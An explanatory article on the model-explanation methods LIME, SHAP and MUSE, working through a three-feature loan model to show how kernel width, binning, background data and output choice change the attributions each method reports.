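# LIME, SHAP and MUSE: what each explains about a model, and when the explanation fails

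## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

LIME, SHAP and MUSE are methods for explaining the predictions of a trained machine-learning model. They need only a set of cases and the model's output for each one. They therefore treat the model as a black box, which a user can query but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Each case consists of features, the model's input variables. A feature might be the applicant's income in a credit model or the presence of a certain word in a spam filter.

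LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction with a short list of features and their positive or negative weights, taken from a simple model that imitates the black box near that case. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also explains one prediction, but gives each feature a number so that the numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), from Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues' *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019), returns a small set of two-level if-then rules, in which an outer condition selects a group of cases and the inner rules give the model's label within that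 group.

SHAP uses a formula from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers had already applied this formula to model predictions before SHAP was introduced in 2017. MUSE grew out of BETA, a method with the same two-level rules, which *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec, 2017) presented. Several unrelated AI systems and benchmarks are also called MUSE, so the method is easier to find by its full name.

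### Why explain a model after training

*GFGE* (2026), a paper on frameworks for explanation, sorts the motives for explanation into commercial, regulatory and technical ones. Lending is a clear example of a regulatory motive. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give rejected applicants a specific reason, as Li notes in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), so a bank must give one even if nobody can understand how its model works.

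The technical reason to explain a model is that a bad model can still get a good test score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. Their explanation of a single prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern that was useless outside the dataset, and the held-out posts could not expose the problem because they came from the same dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical example in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. That problem is hard to spot from predictions alone, but much easier to notice when an explanation lists "patient ID" among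 the reasons.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction and trusting a model. A doctor has to decide whether to act on a prediction about one patient, while a hospital about to install the model has to decide whether it will behave reasonably on patients it has not yet seen. Lakkaraju and colleagues considered a need somewhere between these two, where a doctor may want to know how a depression model treats particular groups of patients, such as smokers who don't exercise.

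A bank or a hospital could avoid all this by using a glass-box model, one simple enough that a person can read each feature's effect directly. If it keeps the black box, it has to rely on post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour produced after training and without changing the model. Post hoc explanation works with almost any model. But as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out, the explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, so it may misdescribe what the model does.

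LIME and MUSE each build a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box either everywhere or near one case. Lundberg and Lee go further and treat every explanation of a prediction as a model, an interpretable approximation of the original. An approximation can be poor in fidelity or stability. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the black box's outputs on a stated set of cases. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or when the case changes slightly.

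The methods also differ in how they use the black box. LIME and SHAP rely on perturbations, altered copies of a case that go into the model to show how the output changes. MUSE starts from a table of existing cases together with the labels that the model gave them. (SHAP also has faster variants for particular kinds of model, such as linear models and deep networks, and these do make use of the internals.)

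### A loan model with eight kinds of applicant

A very small model is enough to show what each method does. It has three yes/no features: J is 1 if the applicant has a stable job, D is 1 if the applicant's debt is low, and H is 1 if the applicant has a long credit history. Otherwise each is 0. The model computes

score = 0.2 + 0.4·J·D + 0.2·H

and the bank approves the loan at a score of 0.5 or above. Three yes/no features make eight types of applicant, and all eight are equally common.

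| Stable job (J) | Low debt (D) | Long history (H) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | deny |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | deny |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | deny |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | deny |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | deny |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | deny |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | approve |

We will explain the applicant in the last row, who has J = D = H = 1 and a score of 0.8. The average score over the eight types is 0.4.

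Nobody needs LIME or SHAP to understand a model this simple. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But a small model is useful as an example because a reader can check any explanation of it against its formula, which is impossible with the models people want explained.

Even this small model is hard to explain one feature at a time, because job and debt enter as a product. A stable job adds 0.4 to the score when debt is low and nothing when debt is high. Suppose someone tries to explain the score of 0.8 by switching off each feature on its own. The score falls to 0.4 without the stable job, to 0.4 without the low debt, and to 0.6 without the long history. These losses add up to 1.0, but switching off all three features together lowers the score by only 0.6. The sum is too large because it counts twice the 0.4 that job and debt contribute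 jointly. Any method that assigns credit to individual features needs a convention for splitting that 0.4, and the formula does not supply one.

The table also shows that explaining a score differs from explaining a decision. A long credit history always adds 0.2 to the score but never changes the decision, because the bank approves exactly those applicants who have both a stable job and low debt. Only an explanation of the score needs to mention credit history. In their usual form, LIME and SHAP explain a numerical output such as this score, while MUSE explains the label, which here is the decision.

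### Local and global, attribution and rule

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. For example, job stability is worth 0.4 to the score of the applicant in the last row but nothing to the score of an applicant with high debt, so a local explanation of the second score could correctly leave it out. LIME and SHAP produce local explanations, although users often collect many of them to get a picture of the whole model. Lakkaraju and colleagues class MUSE as global, but its output is divided into groups of cases, and a user can choose which features define the groups.

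An explanation's form is separate from its scope. An attribution is a number given to a feature for its part in one prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the word only for breaking a single prediction into contributions from each feature. They use "explanation" for the wider category, which also includes examples, counterfactuals (the smallest change to a case that would have changed the output) and rules. A rule for the loan model could be "if the job is stable and the debt is low, approve; otherwise deny."

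Attributions and rules leave out different information. The rule shows that job and debt count only in combination, which a list of three numbers cannot show. Li raises this objection to LIME and SHAP, arguing that a single weight shows how much a feature matters, when it is more useful to know for whom it matters, under what conditions and together with what else. Li is arguing for a rival method that writes its explanations in ordinary language, but the loan model supports the objection. The rule leaves out the amounts. It treats the applicants who score 0.6 and 0.8 alike, and it cannot show that the second applicant's credit history raised her score.

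### The model, its behaviour and the world

People ask for an explanation of "the model" when they may want to know about any of three subjects.

An explanation can describe the model's computation, meaning which output the function gives for any input, including inputs that no applicant will ever present. The formula above is enough to answer any question about this. An explanation can also describe the model's behaviour on real cases, which depends on who applies as well as on the formula. Suppose a branch sees only two kinds of customer, people with a stable job, low debt and a long history, and people with none of these. Everyone there with a long history gets a loan and nobody else does, so "long history, therefore approved" fits the branch's records perfectly, even though credit history never changes the formula's decision. The other six rows of the table are off-data inputs, combinations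 of feature values that do not occur in the branch's data, but the formula still assigns them scores. Finally, an explanation can describe causes in the world, such as whether paying off debt makes a person more likely to repay a new loan, but the formula contains nothing about repayment.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right kind of SHAP explanation depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. An applicant turned down by a bank who wants to know what to change needs an explanation of the particular model the bank uses. A biologist who trains a model to find genes that determine a patient's response to a cancer drug has little interest in that particular model, since many others would have fitted the data about as well. For her, the paper recommends an explanation that spreads credit over correlated genes.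 This gives her a ranking of genes to test further, but she needs those tests to establish whether a gene has an effect.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) makes a related distinction between two users, the auditor and the scientist. An auditor is sceptical of the model, has standards to check it against, and may care a lot about how it behaves on unrealistic inputs. A scientist wants to trust the model and learn from it about the phenomenon. The paper recommends auditing the model first, through several rounds, and drawing scientific conclusions only afterwards.

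LIME, SHAP and MUSE can describe a model's computation or its behaviour on real cases. They cannot establish causes in the world, because they work from the model's outputs, and a model trained to predict will use any correlation that improves its predictions. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge that attributions can be causal under assumptions about how the data were generated, but say that users rarely state those assumptions and that the assumptions hold even less often.

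*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, shows that a feature's effect on a model's prediction can differ from its effect on the outcome. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of every variable, and trained a model on eight features to predict who would renew. According to SHAP, reporting more bugs raised the predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one lowered the chance. Customers who needed the product more reported more of the bugs they met and also renewed more, but that need was not among the eight features. The model also linked larger discounts to fewer renewals, because the simulated sales force gave them to customers who were likely to leave. The true effect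 of a discount was small and positive.

In the simulation, advertising spend had no effect on renewal, but SHAP gave it a positive one, even though the data contained everything needed to correct the error. The missing variable therefore can't fully explain SHAP's errors. Advertising spend rose with monthly usage and recent upgrades, which both drive renewal, and the model used spend as a summary of both. When the same researchers adjusted for those other features with a method designed for causal questions, they found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). SHAP values tracked the true effect well only for the state of the regional economy, which varied independently of the other features.

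SHAP described the model correctly: the model did raise its prediction for customers who reported bugs. A finance team could use the model as it stood to forecast revenue, but an engineering team that took the same chart as advice would wrongly conclude that it should add bugs.

Researchers who want causal answers have to start from something other than a fitted model's inputs and outputs. *FADO* (2026) describes a neural network trained on many simulated datasets whose causal effects are known. Given a new table of data, the network estimates how the average outcome would change if someone intervened on each feature. It works directly from the data instead of explaining a fitted model. In the loan example, the formula guarantees approval if the applicant pays off her debts and keeps her job. We would need repayment records, rather than the eight scores in the table, to tell whether she has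 also become a safer borrower.

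## Producing a LIME explanation

LIME fits a linear surrogate model to the black box's outputs on many perturbations of a case, giving the most influence to the perturbations closest to that case. Every step involves a choice for which the software has a default, and some of these choices substantially change the surrogate's weights.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case x as the surrogate model g that minimises

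L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For a classifier, f gives the probability of one class, so a model with several classes needs a separate explanation for each. The definition allows any family of simple models, including decision trees, but the paper's experiments and the software use linear ones. L is then a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbations:

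L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Each perturbation enters this sum in two forms. The full version, z, goes into the black box; it might be an email with some words missing. The recoded version, z′, is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original case the perturbation still has, and the surrogate works only from this list. The weight of the perturbation is

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between z and x, and σ is the kernel width. An exact copy of the case has weight 1. A perturbation one kernel width away has weight 0.37, and at two kernel widths the weight is down to 0.02.

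In the paper, Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. LIME therefore looks for the linear model with at most K weights that best fits the perturbations near the case.

### From the case to a list of weights

LIME first represents the case as parts that a person can understand. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, but its LIME explanation is about the words. By default, the LIME package treats all occurrences of a word as one part. Its documentation recommends treating each occurrence separately for models that use word order, so that a word can matter in one place and not in another. For an image, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a table, the package divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and a part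 is a statement such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000".

The recoding limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no choice of patches can explain because the tone covers the whole picture. Binning also loses detail. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that two cases whose values fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Two nearly identical cases on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations. Narrower bins follow the case more closely, but each statement in the explanation then covers a smaller range of values.

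LIME next generates the perturbations. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues chose at random how many parts to keep and then which ones, deleting the other words or greying out the other patches. For tables, the program in *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's code for tables, draws each column separately. It picks a bin according to how often the bin occurs in the training data, draws a value from inside that bin, and records a 1 if the original case was in the same bin. With quartiles, each column leaves its original bin about three times in four, so a perturbation of a ten-column case keeps only two or three of the original bins on average. If the user turns binning off, the program draws numerical values around the column's average by default, or around the case if the user chooses that option. Drawing the columns separately also ignores any correlation between them, so some perturbations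 may be off-data inputs.

The model then scores every perturbation, which takes most of the time. With 5,000 perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes for each prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network. For a classifier, the tabular code requires probabilities and stops with an error if the model returns only labels.

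Tabular perturbations are widely scattered, so the explanation is only as local as the kernel makes it. After binning, the squared distance D² is the number of features that have left their original bin. The default kernel width σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The code takes the square root of the paper's kernel, so its weights are exp(−D²/2σ²), and a width set in the software is equivalent to one about 1.4 times larger in the paper's formula. With the default width, a perturbation that moves every feature out of its bin still has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are, so the default neighbourhood of a case covers most of the table.

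For text and images, LIME uses cosine distance, which here depends only on the share of parts removed and is 0.29 when half are removed. A narrower kernel concentrates on small changes instead of averaging the model's behaviour over more distant cases, but it leaves fewer perturbations with much weight. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a teaching chapter, gives no general rule for the width. It describes the definition of a neighbourhood as arbitrary when there is no prior information, and even harder to justify when a model has many features. Default widths also differ between packages. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the same method, defaults to 25, so distance hardly matters unless the table has hundreds of columns.

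LIME then cuts the list down to K features. A small K makes an explanation easier to read but hides features just below the cut. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the features with the lasso, a linear fit with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, and then refitted the chosen ones by weighted least squares. By default, the package instead adds features one at a time if K is six or less, each time taking the one that most improves the fit. If K is larger, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. Its final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Garreau and von Luxburg found that this penalty makes almost no difference with 5,000 perturbations and a reasonable width.

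| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable part | column value in its quartile bin | word | patch |
| Perturbations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75·√columns | 25 | 0.25 |
| Features shown (K) | 10 | 10 | effectively all |

The package lets users change every setting in this table. The three widths are not comparable because the programs measure distance on different scales. An R version of LIME, which tidymodels distributes, also draws 5,000 perturbations but uses Gower distance, which averages the rescaled differences across columns. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants that replace one or more of these steps, including versions for graph neural networks, survival models and time series.

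Each weight in the output is the amount by which the surrogate's prediction falls when that part of the case is removed. A word is removed by deleting it, and a value in a table column by moving it into a different bin. A weight of 0.1 on an income bracket therefore means that the surrogate's prediction would fall by 0.1 if the income were in another bracket, not that each extra unit of income adds 0.1. For images, the usual display shows only the patches with positive weight. Inception wrongly ranked "electric guitar" first for one photograph, with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. The patches displayed for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable.

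The software also returns the surrogate's intercept, its prediction for the original case, and its R², which is the share of the weighted variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. Readers can't tell from the weights alone whether the surrogate fits well, so the prediction and R² are worth checking first.

### The loan applicant

The applicant who scores 0.8 has J = D = H = 1, so her features are already ones and zeros. Each perturbation switches each feature off with probability one half, so with unlimited samples all eight types of applicant come up equally often. With σ = 1, the paper's formula gives her own type a weight of 1, types that differ from her in one feature 0.37, types that differ in two 0.14, and the type that differs in all three 0.05.

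Each feature that is off multiplies the weight by exp(−1/σ²). The share of the total weight that falls on perturbations with low debt is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and this share is the same with or without a stable job. For a very wide kernel p is one half, and for a very narrow one it is close to 1.

The surrogate has only one weight for the job, so its best fit averages the job's effect at low debt (0.4) and at high debt (0), in shares of p and 1 − p. This makes the job's weight 0.4p, and low debt gets the same weight for the same reason. A long history adds 0.2 whatever the other features are, so its weight is 0.2 at every width.

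| Kernel width σ | p | Job and debt, each | History | Surrogate's score (true: 0.80) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1.84 (software default) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| very narrow | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The surrogate's score for the applicant falls short of the true 0.8 by 0.4(1 − p)², also because of the interaction. The term 0.4·J·D adds 0.4 only when both features are on, but a linear surrogate has to add a separate amount for each feature. Its closest approximation to the term is 0.4p·J + 0.4p·D − 0.4p², which equals 0.4 − 0.4(1 − p)² when J and D are both 1. If the model just added separate effects for job and debt, there would be no shortfall and the width would not matter. More perturbations can't remove the shortfall, since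 the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

The narrowest kernel has the best values in the last two columns, but its R² is perfect because it ignores every applicant who differs from this one in more than one feature. Its surrogate scores an applicant with no stable job, high debt and a short history at −0.2, while the true score is 0.2. The surrogate's three weights add up to 1.0, as the three losses did when we switched off one feature at a time.

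So the weight for a stable job can correctly be anything from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the kernel width. A weight of 0.40 is what this applicant would lose if only her job changed, while 0.20 is what a stable job is worth on average across all eight types. Without the kernel width, readers can't tell which of these a LIME weight measures. For the same applicant and model, an analyst would report 0.20 using DIANNA's default and 0.23 using the original package.

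The kernel width can also affect which features appear in the explanation. With a very wide kernel, all three weights are 0.20, so if the analyst asks for only two features, the one left out depends on sampling noise. With σ = 1, the two-feature list omits credit history.

### What theory has proved about the weights

The loan calculation is a special case of a general result. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for any bounded model and with no ridge penalty, tabular LIME's weights converge to fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, and gave a formula for those values. The formula is linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. That is why the loan model's credit-history term could be treated separately from its job-and-debt term.

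The number of perturbations needed to get close to the fixed values depends heavily on the kernel width, σ. For perturbations of ones and zeros, *GLIME* (2023) gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, and that number grows with exp(4/σ²). Narrowing the kernel from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000, and each extra feature multiplies it by at least 16. LIME may need far fewer perturbations than this, but a narrow kernel makes two runs more likely to disagree.

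Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), shows that when a simplified version of tabular LIME is applied to a linear model, each weight is proportional to the model's partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes with that feature. The later paper extends this result to the default version. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limiting weights for text and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the model is smooth, a patch's LIME weight is roughly the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which add up the model's derivatives along a path from a reference image to the real one.

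However, the constant of proportionality can be zero. In tabular LIME, the weight of a feature in a linear model equals its slope times the difference between the feature's average in the case's bin and its average over the other bins. If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the case is just above zero, then with four bins, the case's bin averages 2.5 and the other three average about −0.8, so the weight is 3.3 times the slope. With five bins, the case is in the middle one and both averages are zero, so the weight is zero whatever the slope. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero. An analyst who saw only the five-bin explanation would conclude that none of the features affected the prediction.

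When features interact, the kernel width can change the sign of a weight. Suppose a stable job raised the score by 0.1 for applicants with low debt and lowered it by 0.3 for those with high debt. For an applicant with low debt, LIME's weight for the job would be 0.1p − 0.3(1 − p), where p is the kernel-weighted share of samples with low debt. That weight is +0.1 with a very narrow kernel and −0.1 with a very wide one. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this kind of sign change in a model trained on wine data.

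They recommend large widths, partly because they found that all the weights go to zero as the kernel narrows. In the loan table, the job's weight instead rises to 0.40. The ridge penalty explains the difference. Their experiments used the software's default penalty, which outweighs the data once nearly all the perturbations have lost their weight, and so shrinks the explanation's weights toward zero. With 5,000 perturbations and the default penalty, all three weights for the loan applicant have fallen to about half by the time σ reaches 0.4. A list of tiny weights from a narrow kernel may therefore reflect the penalty rather than the model.

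Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that a feature the model never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object that LIME gives weight to irrelevant features even when the features are independent. In their example, a model uses one pair of features when a switch feature is negative and a different pair when it is positive, and LIME does not reliably identify which pair is active for a given case. The objection is compatible with the proof because the model uses the inactive pair for other cases.

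The same thing happens with another loan applicant, who has a stable job, high debt and a long history. Losing her job would leave her score at exactly 0.4, but at the default width LIME gives her job a weight of 0.17, because many of the perturbations have low debt, and the job affects the score when debt is low. Only a much narrower kernel brings that weight near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a similar effect in decision trees. If a tree's output has a bump in one region, LIME can give positive weight to a feature of a distant case, where the model is flat, only because the case and the bump share a bin for that feature.

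### Submodular pick

A user who wants to judge the whole model from local explanations has time to read only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick (SP-LIME) to choose which cases to show.

To choose which cases to show a user, SP-LIME first explains a large set of cases and puts the absolute values of the weights in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of a feature is the square root of the sum of its column, so a feature that helps to explain many cases scores highly. The coverage of a group of cases is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The algorithm picks the case with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number of cases the user is willing to read. Finding the best group is computationally hard, but this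 greedy procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best coverage. By default, the package explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases and returns five.

A feature adds to coverage only once, so the method avoids repeating the same explanation. But it counts a feature as covered regardless of its effect. In the loan example, the explanation for the applicant with a score of 0.8 already includes all three features. An applicant with high debt would therefore add nothing to coverage, though only such a case would show that a stable job sometimes has no effect on the score. Images pose a further difficulty because a patch in one image has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem open.

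### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, labelled positive or negative, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. They could read the words that mattered directly from these models. With 15,000 perturbations and a list of ten words, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where doing so often changes nothing. The test measured only whether the right words were in the list, not whether their weights were accurate.

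Other tests simulated the user. In one, the researchers planted ten meaningless features that correlated with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated user rejected any planted feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on rejected features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick chose the better forest more often than any other method, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. Real users may not recognise every planted feature they see, as the simulated user did.

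In the next experiment, real people chose between two classifiers for posts about Christianity and atheism. One was the earlier classifier, which relied on misleading header words. The other was trained on the same posts with many of those words removed. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of 819 web pages for each subject (57.3% against 69.0%). Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with no expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations for six documents, with six words in each explanation, and chose which classifier would do better in the real world. Each combination of methods was tested with 100 workers. Most chose correctly under every combination, but they did best with LIME and submodular pick.

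Workers could also repair the bad classifier by marking words to delete. In the first round, ten people each produced a new classifier. In each of the next two rounds, five people revised each classifier from the round before, which brought the number to 250. Average accuracy on the web pages improved, and more so when submodular pick chose the documents. Each chain of three people, one from each round, took just under eleven minutes in total and, with submodular pick, removed about 200 words.

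In the best-known of the experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the classifier got the other two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

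| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that saw the pictures again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures and hearing the questions a second time. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small. The flaw was also unusually easy for LIME to show, because snow fills whole patches of a picture and anyone can recognise it. A classifier that relied on the overall tint of the photographs would have been just as bad, but no choice of patches could have shown the students why.

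## Producing a SHAP explanation

SHAP divides a prediction among the features the way Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing money among people who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee illustrate the problem with three men who share a prize of one dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they have $5 to divide.

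Shapley's solution is to imagine the men joining the team one at a time and credit each with the amount he adds to the prize. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second man adds $4 and the first adds $1. The third man never adds anything. Each man's share is the average of what he adds over all the orders, which is $3 for the first, $2 for the second and nothing for the third.

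### The formula and its properties

Let v(S) be the amount that a group S would earn without the others. With M players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to the group. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, joining an empty team has weight 1/3, joining each of the two possible one-person teams has weight 1/6, and joining last has weight 1/3. Each group size therefore has the same total weight.

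Shapley showed that only this formula has all four of these properties. The payments add up to what the whole team earns (efficiency). Two players who make the same contribution to every group get the same payment (symmetry). A player who never contributes gets nothing (dummy). If two games are combined into one, each player's payment in the combined game is the sum of their payments in the separate games (linearity).

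Lundberg and Lee require SHAP attributions to have three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions and a constant, the base value, to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any feature absent from the case, such as a word that does not occur in an email. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every group of other features rises or stays the same, its attribution does not fall.

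They state that only Shapley values have these three properties, and that symmetry, which an earlier proof by Peyton Young had assumed, is redundant. But under their definitions, the formula is unique only if symmetry is also required. For example, a method that always adds the features in alphabetical order and credits each with its marginal contribution has all three properties, yet it can give different amounts to two features with identical roles.

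Consistency rules out some methods that people used. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small decision trees that predict the risk of a disease. The first predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 for anyone with a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, an older method named after Saabas gives cough 40 points in the first tree and only 25 in the second, although cough matters more there. The Saabas method credits features in the order in which the tree splits on them, and that order differs between the two trees. SHAP gives cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second.

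Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, they told 52 people the story of the three men and asked them to divide the money. Another 30 people saw a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for both and 0 for neither, and divided the score of 2 between the symptoms. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. In the 2018 paper, the first tree predicts 80 for a patient with both symptoms, which is 60 points above its average of 20. When 34 people divided those 60 points between the symptoms, the most common answer was an even split, as in SHAP.

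These results suggest that people find an even split of a joint effect natural when they know the whole rule and it has two or three inputs. Nobody in either study had to use attributions to predict a model's behaviour or find its mistakes, which users of real explanations need to do.

### Choosing the output and the background

The uniqueness theorem determines the division only after someone has chosen a value function. We know what two of the three men would earn without the third, but most models can't score an applicant whose debt is unknown, so the analyst has to decide what the model's output "without debt" means. An earlier method, Shapley regression values, trained a new model for every subset of the features. SHAP keeps the trained model and fills in the unknown features with values from other cases.

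Before computing SHAP values, the analyst chooses which output to explain. For a classifier, this could be the probability p of a class or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The analyst can also explain the model's loss on a case with a known outcome. A positive attribution then means that the feature made the prediction worse. The attributions are in the units of the chosen output.

The analyst then chooses the background data, the reference cases that supply values for the unknown features. To find v(S), the program keeps the values of the features in S from the case being explained, copies the other values from a background case, and runs the model. It repeats this for every background case and averages the outputs. When S is empty, v(S) is the base value, the model's average output over the background data. The program then puts these averages into Shapley's formula.

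*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three value functions. Baseline SHAP takes the unknown features from a single reference case. Interventional SHAP draws them from a distribution without regard to the known features, as in the procedure above. Conditional SHAP draws them as they occur together with the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version, then assumed the features were independent to make it easier to compute. Their general-purpose program, Kernel SHAP, is interventional by default, as Sarpong and Commey note. Interventional and conditional SHAP agree when the features are independent, as in the loan example, but can differ a lot when features are correlated.

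### The loan applicant

We can now explain the score of 0.8 for the applicant with a stable job, low debt and a long credit history. We use all eight types of applicant as the background.

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| job | 0.50 |
| debt | 0.50 |
| history | 0.50 |
| job, debt | 0.70 |
| job, history | 0.60 |
| debt, history | 0.60 |
| all three | 0.80 |

Learning about the job raises the average by 0.10 if debt is still unknown and by 0.20 if we already know that debt is low. Job comes before debt in half of the orders, so its attribution is 0.15. Debt gets 0.15 for the same reason. History adds 0.10 wherever it comes in the order. This is half of its 0.2 in the formula, because half of the background applicants already have a long history. The base value and the three attributions add up to the score: 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.80.

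These numbers depend on the background and on the output being explained. The next table gives five explanations for the same applicant. The second and third rows each use a single declined applicant as the background. The fourth row explains the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for denial.

| Output | Background | Base value | Job | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | all eight types | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
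| score | no job, high debt, short history | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| score | stable job, high debt, long history | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| decision | all eight types | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| log-odds of score | all eight types | −0.448 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.490 |

The first and third rows start from the same base value and end at the same score. In the first, all three features get credit, while in the third, debt gets all of it because the two applicants being compared differ only in debt. Both rows are correct. The first explains why this applicant scores higher than the average applicant, and the third explains why she scores higher than one particular person. Readers can't tell which comparison a SHAP explanation makes unless it states its background.

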